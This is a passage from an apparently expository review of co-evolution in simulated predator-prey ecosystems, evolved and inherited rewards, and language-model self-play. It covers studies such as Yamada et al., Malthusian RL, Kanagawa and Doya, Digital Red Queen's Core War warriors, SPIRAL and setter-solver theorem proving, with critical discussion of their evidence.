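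This suggests that the prey were still improving and the predators had stopped. It is better evidence than the cycles because all three kinds lived in the same world and faced the same opponents. But it doesn't show what the prey had improved at. They may have become better at escaping, or only at finding mates.

### Faster evolution of bodies

In the third environment, each predator had a speed and an attack strength, and each prey had a speed and a resilience. Each attack reduced the prey's resilience by the predator's attack strength, and the prey died when its resilience ran out. For each new agent, the program picked two parents at random from the living population, blended their traits and occasionally added a random mutation. Agents that survived longer had more chances to become parents, so selection favoured useful traits without any explicit score. Offspring inherited only these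 physical traits, whereas agents in some later ecosystems also inherit networks or rewards.

After 200,000 steps, attack and resilience had risen much further among trained agents than among agents that acted at random. Yamada and colleagues attribute this to more frequent encounters between predators and prey. These traits matter more often when predators are skilled at finding prey, so selection acts on them faster.

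This is what Brockhurst and colleagues describe as an escalatory arms race, and it changed the two sides' relative positions little. Average attack and average resilience stayed close in both conditions, though both were higher with trained agents. The paper mentions no disadvantage of a strong attack or high resilience, such as a greater need for food, so nothing in the rules would have stopped the escalation. It also compares only trained and random behaviour. Hand-written rules for chasing and fleeing might have accelerated evolution just as much.

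### Cycles from chance

Because the cycles in the second environment shrank, Yamada and colleagues think they are quasi-cycles rather than the kind the Lotka-Volterra equations describe. Quasi-cycles arise when chance keeps disturbing a system that would otherwise settle down.

A playground swing works in a similar way. After a single push, it swings less and less until it stops. If people keep bumping into it at random, it keeps moving, mostly at its natural rhythm, because it responds most strongly to bumps that match that rhythm. In a population, the bumps are individual births and deaths. *Resonant noise amplification in a predator-prey model with quasi-discrete generations* (2023) describes how this randomness can sustain small oscillations. In an infinitely large population, the random events would average out and the oscillations would die away.

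The title of another paper, *Predator-prey cycles from resonant amplification of demographic stochasticity*, describes the mechanism. Individuals in such a model don't need to learn, or even to behave differently from one another.

Yamada and colleagues compared each population curve with a copy of itself shifted in time to distinguish quasi-cycles from a regular limit cycle. If a population peaks exactly every 1,000 steps, the curve still matches its copy after a shift of 10,000 steps. In a quasi-cycle, chance makes some peaks early and others late, so the match fades quickly as the shift grows. The curves from the first environment looked like a limit cycle and those from the second like quasi-cycles.

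The distinction matters because a short stretch of either kind can look like a Lotka-Volterra cycle. For the bachelor's thesis *Ecosystem Simulation for Environmental Policies using Reinforcement Learning*, Lopez Ruiz (2026) trained predators and prey with Q-tables and tested them in 50 runs of 2,000 steps. In the most successful version, the populations coexisted, but the fluctuations in their numbers turned out to be random noise. The agents had also learned to exploit the edges of the grid. Policies that led to more natural hunting failed to keep both species alive.

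### What learning adds

Population cycles appear in equations that do not model behaviour, among agents that move at random, and as a result of chance births and deaths, so they are not a sign of intelligence. But learning can determine whether a particular world has cycles, as it did in Yamada and colleagues' mating environment.

Karlsson (2021), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Three-Species Predator-Prey Ecosystem*, found the same in a simulation of grass, deer and wolves. The populations cycled when the animals had trained but not when they acted at random. Karlsson then measured how the animals' rates of eating, growth and death changed with population density, and found that the rates did not follow the Lotka-Volterra assumptions. Population cycles that resemble Lotka-Volterra cycles therefore do not prove that the equations describe the animals' behavior.

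A master's thesis by Palak (2026), *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for predator-prey ecosystem*, suggests that the agents' competence matters more to an ecosystem's survival than how they acquired it. In its simulation, sheep had to move between grass and water while avoiding wolves. After four million steps of training, ecosystems with learned behaviour survived about as well as one whose animals followed hand-written rules. The tests stopped after 4,000 steps, so they could not detect later differences in survival.

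The designer's choices also have a large influence on population numbers, and when researchers choose birth rates and food supplies to obtain cycles, the cycles are partly a result of those choices. Mandl, Chaturvedi and van Gerven (2026), in *Tuning Agent-Based Predator-Prey Models Toward Lotka-Volterra Dynamics*, warn that small changes to such a model can make a population explode, collapse or get stuck at an artificial limit. They use a program to search for environmental settings that produce lasting cycles, with a lag between the two species and no extinction. They run this search first for sheep and wolves with random controllers and only then for animals with evolved ones.

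Skill seems to let predators survive with fewer prey. This can make population swings smaller and more regular, and make predators less likely to starve before the prey recover. Continued learning lets predators adjust when conditions change. Neither effect requires an arms race. Yang and colleagues' predators adapted even though their prey never learned.

### Do predators calm an ecosystem and prey upset it?

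Learning may affect an ecosystem differently depending on whether predators or prey do the learning. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* reports that learning by predators tends to stabilize an ecosystem, while learning by prey tends to destabilize it. It cites four studies for this finding, but only two of them, both by largely the same team, clearly make that claim.

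In the first study, *Deep-Reinforcement Learning-Based Co-Evolution in a Predator–Prey System*, Wang, Cheng and Wang (2019) placed 500 predators and 2,000 prey on a 100 by 100 grid. They varied which agents learned, when learning started and how often the networks trained. The table shows average numbers over 20,000 steps.

| Who learned | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 881 | 1,655 |
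| Predators only | 934 | 1,849 |
| Prey only | 813 | 1,760 |
| Both | 730 | 1,732 |
| Both, but prey started 500 steps later | 825 | 1,944 |
| Both, but predators started 500 steps later | 565, then extinct | 3,617 |
| Both, but predators trained twice as often | 532, then extinct | 3,790 |
| Both, but prey trained twice as often | 819 | 1,922 |

Both populations were larger when only the predators learned than when neither side did. When only the prey learned, they gained less and the number of predators fell. The predators died out in two of the runs in which both sides learned.

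Each row comes from a single run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The two extinctions are especially hard to interpret. In one, the predators started learning too late, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the predators fell behind their prey. In the other, the predators trained more often than the prey, and the researchers suggest that the predators finished learning too early, which let the prey adapt to a strategy that was no longer changing. Both explanations are possible, but together they could account for almost any extinction. Repeated runs would show whether the timing mattered.

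The same study also contains evidence against the general claim. During training, prey numbers fluctuated less when only the prey learned than when only the predators did, and the fluctuations shrank considerably when both learned. The clearest sign of instability came from a different test, in which Wang and colleagues ran an ecosystem for 1,500 steps with random behaviour and then suddenly gave one or both species their trained networks. Trained predators made both populations larger and steadier, while trained prey set off large swings that brought the predators close to extinction several times before the ecosystem eventually stabilised again. The swings may therefore have been caused by the sudden change in behaviour rather than by prey learning as such.

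The rewards may have helped the predators coexist with their prey. A predator received 20 points for every prey in a neighbouring cell, 10 for every prey two cells away and 1 for each one farther away but still in view. It lost 10 points if it saw none. Wang and colleagues intended this to encourage hunting, but the points came from being near living prey, so predators had an immediate reason to stay where prey were plentiful. Ritz and colleagues' predators instead had to learn restraint from the consequences of overhunting.

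The second study, Wang, Zheng and Wang (2020), *A reinforcement learning-based predator-prey model*, also found that learning by predators stabilised the ecosystem, while learning by prey caused oscillations and a higher risk of extinction for predators. But when both learned, predators were more numerous and their numbers steadier than when either side learned alone, whereas the 2019 study had found fewer predators when both learned than when only one side did.

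The other two studies support the simpler conclusion that learning helps. In *Co-evolution in predator prey through reinforcement learning* (Olsen and Fraczkowski, 2015), predators and prey learned during their lives and passed on what they had learned to their offspring. Both species became more successful, and the ecosystem also improved overall when only one of them learned. The summary of the results mentions no destabilising effect when prey learn.

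In *Co-Evolution of Predator-Prey Ecosystems by Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained predators and prey and compared them with agents that acted at random. Predators received a point only for a catch, so they were not rewarded for keeping prey nearby. To make training more stable, the researchers first searched for a good response by each side to the other's current policy, then used these responses to improve both policies. In all three runs with different random seeds, the trained populations were larger and fluctuated less than the random ones.

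Like Wang and colleagues, Park and colleagues switched an ecosystem from random to trained behaviour partway through, in their case after 500 steps. Both populations then grew and fluctuated less. Because they always trained both species, their study can't separate the effects of predator and prey learning. But it shows that prey can learn without upsetting an ecosystem if the predators learn too.

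*Decoding species coexistence* (2025) studies a game with three species in which each agent is both predator and prey. Each species hunts one of the others and flees from the third, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the standard version, the species die out if they move around too much. When the agents used Q-tables to decide where to move, with rewards for catching prey and for surviving, extinction became much rarer and the oscillations weaker. The agents had finished learning before these tests began, so the stability came from what they had already learned.

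The agents had learned to escape from their predators and to stay close to their prey. According to the 2026 review, coexistence depended on a balance between these two tendencies and was at risk when one became too strong. This explanation may be a better guide than the rule that predators stabilize an ecosystem and prey destabilize it, because it allows for either side becoming too good at its task.

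## Ecosystems in which survivors reproduce

In most of the ecosystems described so far, a predator that ate well left more offspring, but its offspring behaved like other predators because they all used the same network. Yamada and colleagues let offspring inherit attack strength or resilience, but not behaviour. If offspring inherit something that shapes their behaviour, a behaviour can spread without being rewarded, because agents that behave that way leave more offspring.

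Inheritance also separates reward from fitness, the number of descendants an agent leaves. A prey agent rewarded for resting may learn to maximize its reward and then starve. If offspring inherit their parents' reward functions, such a reward function dies out with the agents that carry it.

### Crowded islands

The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that rising incomes lead to larger populations. *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a training method. A species that does well in one place becomes more numerous there, and the crowding makes its old strategy less rewarding.

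The method runs many copies of a game, called islands. All members of a species share one policy network, which learns from their experience on every island. Before each episode, the program assigns each member to an island at random. The probability of island i is

μ(i) = e^w(i) / Σⱼ e^w(j),

where w(i) is a weight that the program adjusts. After the episode, it calculates φ(i), the average total reward of the species' members on island i, and updates the weights:

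w ← w + α Σᵢ ∇μ(i) × (φ(i) − η log μ(i))

For a single island j, the change is αμ(j) × (F(j) − F̄), where F(j) is the bracketed term for that island and F̄ is its average over all islands, weighted by μ. Islands with above-average results therefore gain members. The term with η gives a bonus to islands with few members, so that the species doesn't abandon them. In one experiment η was 1.5, which gives an island with 1 per cent of a species a bonus of about 6.9 and an island with half of it about 1.

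Suppose a species is split evenly between two islands, and each member earns 30 points on the first and 10 on the second. With the α of 0.0001 from the same experiment, the first island's share of the species rises from 50 to about 50.025 per cent, so population sizes change slowly, over thousands of episodes.

The total number of agents in this system stays at 960 to limit computation, so one island can gain members only if others lose them. No agent is born or dies, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the process is closer to migration than to reproduction.

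The method was tested on a game called Clamity, in which agents start as clam larvae in the middle of a map. A larva can swim or settle, and once it settles, it grows a shell and filters food for the rest of the 250 steps. The best places to settle are patches of nutrients more than ten steps away, beyond what the larva can see at the start. Settling one step earlier gives an agent one more step of feeding, so an agent that learns from its rewards soon learns to settle immediately and never finds the patches.

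Clams whose shells touch get no food, so larvae on a crowded island have a reason to swim away from each other, and some of them reach the patches. This setup directly tests "exploration by exploitation".

To compare training methods fairly, the researchers tested agents from each method alone on an island:

| Training | Result when playing alone |
|---|---|
| Alone | Always settled too early |
| Alone, with a bonus for curiosity | Found the patches occasionally, mostly early in training |
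| In groups of 32 | Found the patches, but less consistently, and later went back to settling early |
| In groups of changing size | Found the patches and kept using them |

Most of the benefit seems to come from crowding, since groups of a fixed size also found the patches. Letting group sizes change apparently made the result more reliable. It also meant the researchers didn't have to guess the right size, since they chose 32 for the fixed groups after seeing the changing populations settle near that number.

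The second game, Allelopathy, rewards a division of labour. Agents eat two types of shrub, each of which suppresses the other's growth. An agent's reward rises with each consecutive shrub of the same type it eats, but drops back to one point when it switches. Specialists in one type therefore help specialists in the other by clearing away competing shrubs. Four species with separate networks earned more than a single species, both in total and per member. A single network would have to contain both specialisms and a rule for choosing between them, whereas separate species could drift into different roles.

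### Inherited fear

In the flocking experiments, researchers fixed the prey's rewards and observed what the prey learned. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, let the rewards evolve too. Each agent inherits four weights, which determine its reward at every step:

r = w_food × n + 0.01 × w_act × a + 0.1 × w_prey × s_prey + 0.1 × w_predator × s_predator

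Here n is the number of items eaten and a is how strongly the agent moves. The two s terms measure how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 (none in view) to 1 (touching). The researchers treat a negative w_predator in prey as a form of fear. A prey with a w_predator of −10 loses half a point per step when a predator is at a closeness of 0.5. If its food weight is 10, twenty such steps cancel the reward from one meal.

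Newborns inherit their parent's reward weights with random changes, but not its policy. Each starts with a random neural network and learns its behavior through PPO, the algorithm used to train the hide-and-seek agents. Since all reward weights start near zero, the first agents have almost no incentive to learn to eat. Agents that happen to inherit a larger reward for eating eat more and store more energy, which makes them more likely to reproduce.

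Kanagawa and Doya simulated up to 450 prey and 50 predators in the same arena for 10.24 million steps, using five random seeds. The populations rose and fell about every 100,000 steps.

The food weight rose almost to its maximum of 10 in both species. Predators evolved a positive weight for seeing prey and a negative one for moving, which saves energy between their rare meals. Prey evolved a strong positive weight for seeing other prey, and many formed groups.

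Some prey lineages evolved a fear of predators, but more evolved an attraction to them and followed them around. Following a predator can be safer than it sounds, because predators can see and bite only what is in front of them. Family trees from the five runs show that fearful prey almost always had a positive weight for seeing other prey, and that many descended from prey attracted to both predators and other prey. The attraction to other prey therefore tended to evolve before fear. The rules were the same in all five runs, so they didn't determine whether a lineage would evolve fear of predators or attraction to them.

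Kanagawa and Doya conclude that grouping matters more for survival than fear does. Prey that were more attracted to each other had more offspring and a lower risk of being eaten, but these are correlations. Predators killed only about 1 per cent of the prey in this setting, so protection may explain little of the difference in offspring. The researchers suggest two explanations that don't require grouping to prevent attacks. Newborns near other prey might learn faster, and predators might lead their followers to food.

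The results changed considerably when the researchers altered the threat:

| Threat | Average number of prey | Reaction to the threat | Reaction to other prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators with small mouths | 308 | More attraction than fear | Mostly avoidance |
| Predators with medium mouths | 276 | More attraction than fear | Mostly attraction |
| Predators with large mouths | 263 | Mostly fear | Mostly attraction |
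| Predators whose rewards don't evolve | 319 | Mostly fear | Mostly avoidance |
| Pitfalls instead of predators | 363 | Mostly attraction | – |

A larger mouth makes hunting easier, so the first three rows suggest that better hunters produce more fear. Predators whose rewards didn't evolve also produced fear, even though they were poor hunters. Kanagawa and Doya argue that fearing these predators is useful because they are easy to avoid, and that following them has no benefit because they don't chase prey towards food.

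The predators in the fourth row were unskilled as well as not co-evolving, so the row doesn't isolate the effect of removing co-evolution. Their reward weights stayed near zero, which gave them little reason to learn to hunt. The random opponents in *Co-Evolving Complexity* raise a similar problem. A fairer test would freeze the predators' reward weights only once they hunt well.

Touching a pitfall drained 50 units of energy and was often fatal, and more than 80 per cent of deaths happened this way. The agents still evolved an attraction to pitfalls because uneaten food accumulated around them, and agents that survived there left more offspring than those that kept away.

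### Evolution without rewards

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) uses no reward. Each agent has its own neural network, which doesn't change during the agent's life. A child receives a copy of its parent's network with a small random change to every weight. This is evolution rather than reinforcement learning, because no agent learns from experience.

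The agents live on grids ranging from 64 by 64 to 1,024 by 1,024 cells, and the largest worlds held more than 60,000 agents at once. Agents need water, energy and biomass, the material they use to build offspring. The total biomass is constant, and an agent that dies leaves its share where it died.

This rule allowed the agents to deplete their own habitat. In a world with water on one side and a beach on the other, agents sometimes wandered onto land, couldn't find their way back and died. Over many generations, these deaths moved most of the biomass from the water to the beach, where the survivors couldn't reach it. In one run the population died out after about 185,000 steps.

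When agents could sense which direction they were facing, some lineages evolved the ability to walk inland, eat the biomass and return to the water. The researchers call this mining, and consider it to have emerged once the biomass on land falls at least 10 per cent below its peak. They ran each combination of world size and sensors four times, for up to two million steps.

| World size | Mining with compass | Extinct with compass | Mining without compass | Extinct without compass |
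|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The compass made the biggest difference, but it wasn't always essential. On an island, agents without a compass evolved mining in three of four runs. The compass helped less in worlds with a lake or a channel, where walking in a fixed direction doesn't always lead back to water.

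In a larger set of 192 runs, populations in 128 by 128 worlds died out at about 25 times the rate of those in 512 by 512 worlds, and mining emerged about six times as fast in the larger worlds. The starting number of agents made no clear difference. On a 256 by 256 grid, populations that started with 128 agents evolved mining as often as those that started with 8,192, because all of them soon grew or shrank to about the number the world could support.

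Bejjani and colleagues tested whether a large world behaves like the average of many small ones. They compared four worlds of 512 by 512 cells with 64 worlds of 128 by 128, which have the same total area. Mining emerged in all the large worlds but unreliably in the small ones. They conclude that scale changes the ecological dynamics themselves.

The comparison rules out averaging, but a large world also has an advantage that requires no new dynamics, because its parts are connected and a discovery in one place can spread everywhere. Suppose mining has a 30 per cent chance of emerging in any area of 128 by 128 cells. A 512 by 512 world contains 16 such areas, so the chance that it emerges in at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or about 99.7 per cent. Survivors in one area can also repopulate another where all the agents have died. Bejjani and colleagues list the greater number of mutations as one reason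 large worlds succeed.

In some large worlds, biomass built back up on land after the first miners had cleared it, and agents evolved mining again. They faced much the same problem as before, so mining did not start an endless series of harder challenges.

### When agents can see their victims

In another set of runs, the world was entirely ocean and agents could attack. An attack killed every agent in the three-by-three square in front of the attacker, which could then eat what the victims left behind. Any agent could therefore be predator or prey, so the two roles did not belong to separate species.

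Some agents could see a seven-by-seven square around them, and others were blind. Sighted agents moved less and ate more. On the 512 by 512 grid, their populations averaged about 16,300, compared with 7,300 for blind agents, and they attacked less often but more accurately.

| World size | Kills per attack, sighted agents | Kills per attack, blind agents |
|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
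| 256 × 256 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 512 × 512 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

The paper describes vision as a greater advantage in larger worlds. The gap grew because blind agents did worse as worlds got larger, while sighted agents were about equally accurate at every size. Accurate predation therefore depended on vision rather than scale. In small worlds, blind agents killed about as many victims per attack as sighted ones, possibly because they sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where an unaimed attack can hit several others.

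Agents that saw only a three-by-three square behaved much like blind ones, while widening the view from seven-by-seven to nine-by-nine added little. On a 256-by-256 grid, when the researchers halved the damage from each attack, attacks became rarer and less deadly, and the population grew. Predation thus evolved only to the extent that it benefited the attackers. The researchers didn't place late agents among early ones, so the study can't show whether attackers and their victims kept improving against each other.

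### Rewards for helping relatives

Evolution can favour an agent that helps others at its own expense if they carry the same genes. Biologists call the success of an individual's genes, including the copies in its relatives, inclusive fitness. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, propose using it as a reward. Each agent has a list of genes, and h(i, j) is the fraction that agents i and j have in common. Agent i then receives

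rᵢ* = Σⱼ h(i, j) × rⱼ,

which is its own reward plus everyone else's, weighted by similarity.

They tested this in the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can give up c points to give the other a larger benefit of b points. A selfish player never does so. Under the new reward, helping changes a player's total by hb − c, so the total rises whenever hb > c. If two players share three of their four genes (h = 3/4) and helping means giving up 2 points, the benefit must be more than about 2.7 points. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to predict when animals will help their relatives.

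In the first experiment, 64 agents with different genes played against each other and learned separately how to treat each opponent. They cooperated with opponents that were similar enough to satisfy the rule. With ordinary rewards, they all stopped cooperating. In the second experiment, agents couldn't tell opponents apart, and cooperation was more common when they mostly met members of their own genetic group.

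The match with Hamilton's rule in the first experiment is almost guaranteed, because the reward makes cooperation the better choice exactly when the rule is satisfied. The result shows that the agents learned to maximise their reward, but not that evolution would produce such a reward. The measure of similarity also counts genes shared by chance, whereas relatedness in biology counts only similarity beyond what random members of the population share. With two variants of each gene, two random strangers share half their genes on average, so they would cooperate whenever b is more than twice c.

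The agents in these experiments did not reproduce, but Rosseau and colleagues plan to use the reward in Neural MMO, a large survival game, with births, mutations and limited food. They conjecture that this would start an arms race of increasingly complex strategies. They also expect alliances that don't fit into fixed teams. For example, an agent that shares 60 per cent of its genes with each of two others might mediate between them if they share only 20 per cent with each other. The dilemmas they tested are too simple to support these hypotheses.

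*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) had already tested a similar reward in a world with births and deaths. At each step, an agent received a point for every living agent with the same genes, itself included. When it died, it received a final reward for the relatives expected to live on. Five families competed for food on a grid, where agents could also attack each other and take their victims' food.

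Behaviour went through four stages. The agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. Then they gathered enough food to reproduce, so they met relatives more often and killed more of them. Next they learned to spare their relatives, and lifespans rose to their highest level. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, passing on their food.

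Killing relatives became common only after families had grown, so success in one stage created the problem for the next. This makes the sequence a good example of an autocurriculum, though one driven partly by conflict within families. However, the agents were helped by what they could observe and how they were rewarded. Each could observe directly how closely related its neighbours were, so it had to learn only how to use this information. The final reward also gave old agents a direct incentive to sacrifice themselves.

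Abrantes and colleagues compared their method with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that searches for better network weights without using the details of each agent's life. The families trained with the new reward grew larger and quickly drove the CMA-ES families to extinction when they shared a world. But CMA-ES was not designed for opponents that keep changing, as the researchers acknowledge, so the result is weak evidence against evolutionary methods in general.

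### What parents pass on

The word "evolution" covers quite different arrangements in these studies.

| Study | What offspring inherit | What agents learn during life | What puts them under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | No births, but each species shares a network | The species' shared policy | Crowding on successful islands |
| Kanagawa and Doya | Reward weights | A policy, from scratch | Food, space and predators |
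| Bejjani and colleagues | A mutated copy of the parent's network | Nothing | Scarce resources and attacks |
| Rosseau and colleagues | No births, and genes stay fixed | Whether to cooperate | Payoffs weighted by shared genes |

When offspring inherit rewards but not policies, every newborn has to learn to eat before it starves. *Habitats* (2026) avoids this by keeping each surviving reward program together with the policy trained on it. Only new reward programs get a policy that has to learn from scratch.

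Wu, Li and Yu (2026), in *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, measured how much offspring gain from inheriting what their parents learned. Their agents live on a small grid without predators and choose between resting, harvesting and dividing. When children inherited part of their parents' learning, the population filled at least 95 per cent of the grid for a sustained period in all 20 runs. At most 2 of 20 populations did so when children instead received random changes of the same size, spread over all possible situations.

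About a quarter of those random changes, by squared size, affected situations that could never occur, so the apparently enormous difference came from a flawed comparison. The researchers then randomised only which actions the changes favoured, leaving the changes in the situations where the parents had learned something. With this fairer control, 18 of 20 populations succeeded, though they took about three times as long on average. Inheriting learned preferences therefore mainly made the population grow faster. When Wu and colleagues erased newborns' inherited preferences in a separate experiment, only 6 of 20 populations succeeded, which supports the view that having to relearn everything holds a population back.

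It is still unclear whether evolution or learning should shape more of the network. *Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026) compared agents whose networks only evolved, agents that also learned in one part of the network, and agents that learned in all of it. Both kinds of learning agent scored higher during training. But when the researchers froze the networks and let them compete for space, the winner depended on the network's design, the training run and the random conditions of the contest. With only three training runs per condition, the results don't establish which method is best.

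## Language models as competitors

The evolving agents in the last section passed on networks or rewards with random changes, most of which were useless or harmful. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, can make better-informed changes to a computer program because its training text includes a lot of code. Language models can also compete directly, by playing games or setting each other problems. But they start with far more knowledge than a hide-and-seek agent, which makes it harder to tell what they learned from competing.

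### Programs that fight over memory

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs, called warriors, for Core War, a programming game from 1984. The warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, and the last one running wins.

The memory is a ring of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. A warrior starts at a random place with one process, which runs its instructions one after another, and the warriors take turns. A process ends if it runs an instruction called DAT, so warriors attack by writing DATs where their opponents are about to run. Some scatter DATs throughout the memory, and others search for the opponent first. A warrior can also copy itself or start more processes, so that it survives losing one.

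A battle between N warriors distributes N points evenly over up to 80,000 steps, and the warriors still alive at each step share that step's points. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5.

The method works as follows:

1. Start with one warrior, which in the main experiment was written by a person.
2. Ask the language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to modify a program, and run the result in a battle with all previous champions.
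3. Sort the programs into a grid by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keep only the best program in each cell.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, choosing a program from the grid at random each time.
5. Add the best program to the list of champions and begin a new round.

The model receives a manual for the programming language but no battle results, and its weights never change. Any improvement over the rounds therefore comes from selection. The grid preserves unusual programs that may later lead to good ones. When all programs competed for a single cell, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

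Old champions never adapt, so the method is closer to the archives used with robots than to two populations that evolve together. *Digital Red Queen*, Sakana AI's summary of its work with MIT, suggests letting many warriors evolve at the same time, as real populations do.

### Are the warriors getting better?

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors. For 283 of them, at least one evolved program won or drew. But the average evolved program beat or tied only 27.9 per cent of the human-written warriors, so most evolved programs were specialists.

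The researchers then ran the full method from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions one at a time against 317 human-written warriors. They defined a champion's generality as the share of these warriors that it beat or tied. Average generality rose over the rounds, and one of the better champions beat 80 per cent of the human-written warriors and tied another 4 per cent.

This is good evidence of progress beyond the opponents in a single run. Miconi and Channon had recommended testing against opponents from independent runs, and programs written by people are even more independent. But it does not establish global progress in the strict sense, because the 317 warriors are a sample and none was designed to beat the new champions. Nolfi and Floreano's robots often lost to newcomers evolved to beat them, and Kumar and colleagues did not test their champions against such opponents.

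It is also unclear how much of the progress came from facing new opponents, because the full method gave the search more rounds and let it build on earlier champions. An equally long search against one fixed opponent would have helped separate these effects.

The researchers found 77 per cent fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles of three warriors when new warriors faced up to ten previous champions instead of only the latest. Warriors still became more general when they faced only the latest champion, so cycling did not prevent improvement.

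### Similar results from different code

As the rounds went on, champions from separate runs became more alike in their results against the 317 human-written warriors, but not in their code. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species evolve similar traits, such as eyes, through different genetic changes.

The evidence doesn't fully support the comparison. The researchers measured how well each warrior did against each opponent, not which tactics it used. Better warriors will have more similar results whatever their tactics. Two warriors that each beat 30 per cent of opponents may get the same result against as few as 40 per cent of them, while two that each beat 90 per cent must get the same result against at least 80 per cent. Some of the convergence may therefore reflect rising skill.

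The convergence was also weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. Within each run, the champions' results changed less and less from round to round. The method itself causes part of this slowdown, because the second champion doubles the number of opponents, while the tenth increases it by only a ninth.

### Learning to reason by playing games

In Core War, the language model learned nothing. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead trained language models through self-play, then tested whether they had improved at mathematics and science questions.

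In this study, the same language model plays both sides of three two-player zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, and a negotiation game in which players trade resources. On each turn the model writes out its reasoning and then its move, and at the end of the game it receives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training makes the model more likely to produce the reasoning and moves that led to better-than-expected results.

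A player's expected score depends on its role. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.3 points and the second −0.3, a 1-point win is 0.7 above expectation for the first player and 1.3 above for the second. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate running average for each role in each game. Without these separate averages, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 per cent.

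The next table shows average scores on eight reasoning tests. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
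| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play did better than imitation for every model, so the gains did not come only from seeing well-played games. But the gains were large only for the first three models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or solve reasoning problems. Self-play may have mainly taught these models to use abilities they already had.

### Does a moving opponent help?

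To test whether the opponent had to keep improving, Liu and colleagues also trained models on the same games against opponents that never changed. Performance collapsed when the opponent played random moves. When the opponent was another language model, either Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, performance improved at first but then levelled off below that of self-play.

The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0 per cent at step 16 to 62.5 per cent at step 384. Its win rate against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50 and 53 per cent. Liu and colleagues take this second result as confirmation that self-play keeps providing a suitable challenge. But as in hide-and-seek, a win rate near 50 per cent could equally mean that learning had stopped, so the reasoning scores are better evidence that the model kept improving.

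The fixed opponents also differed in strength from the opponents in self-play. Early in training, the model lost every game to Gemini, so it had little to learn from, like the robots with the bootstrap problem. A fairer control would use a frozen copy of the model from partway through self-play.

Qwen3-4B-Base reached 43.4 after training on Kuhn poker alone, almost as high as with all three games. Kuhn poker has only three cards and few strategies to discover, which is another reason to doubt that a long sequence of new challenges explains the gains. Practice at weighing options, with a clear result at the end, may matter more than the opponent's progress. Liu and colleagues also report that the gains began to level off with longer training.

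A larger supply of games seems to help somewhat. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 26 new games and checked each against a second, independently written version. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model playing these games against itself, which raised its average on 13 tests from 45.5 to 62.5. The same amount of imitation on SPIRAL's three games gave 60.6. Self-play then raised the average only from 62.5 to 64.9, so most of the improvement came from imitating the larger model.

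### One model sets the problems, another solves them

Language models can also compete in different roles, as predators and prey do. One model, the setter, writes problems, and another, the solver, tries to solve them. The setter gets a higher reward when its problems are difficult but not impossible. As the solver improves, old problems stop being difficult and the setter has to write new ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review, describes two systems of this kind, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, that use no problems written by people.

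*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test so far. The solver had to prove 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. For each statement the solver had not yet proved, the setter wrote a simpler, related one. A third model, the guide, scored these new statements for relevance and clarity. All three started as copies of the same model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

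The solver tried each problem eight times. If it never succeeded, or if the problem was among the easiest 30 per cent in the batch, the setter received nothing. Otherwise its reward was

(1 − share of attempts that succeeded) × guide's score.

Suppose the solver proves a statement in two of eight attempts and the guide scores the statement 6 out of 8. The setter then receives 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 points before rescaling. If the statement is equally hard but needlessly convoluted, the guide scores it 0 and the setter receives nothing.

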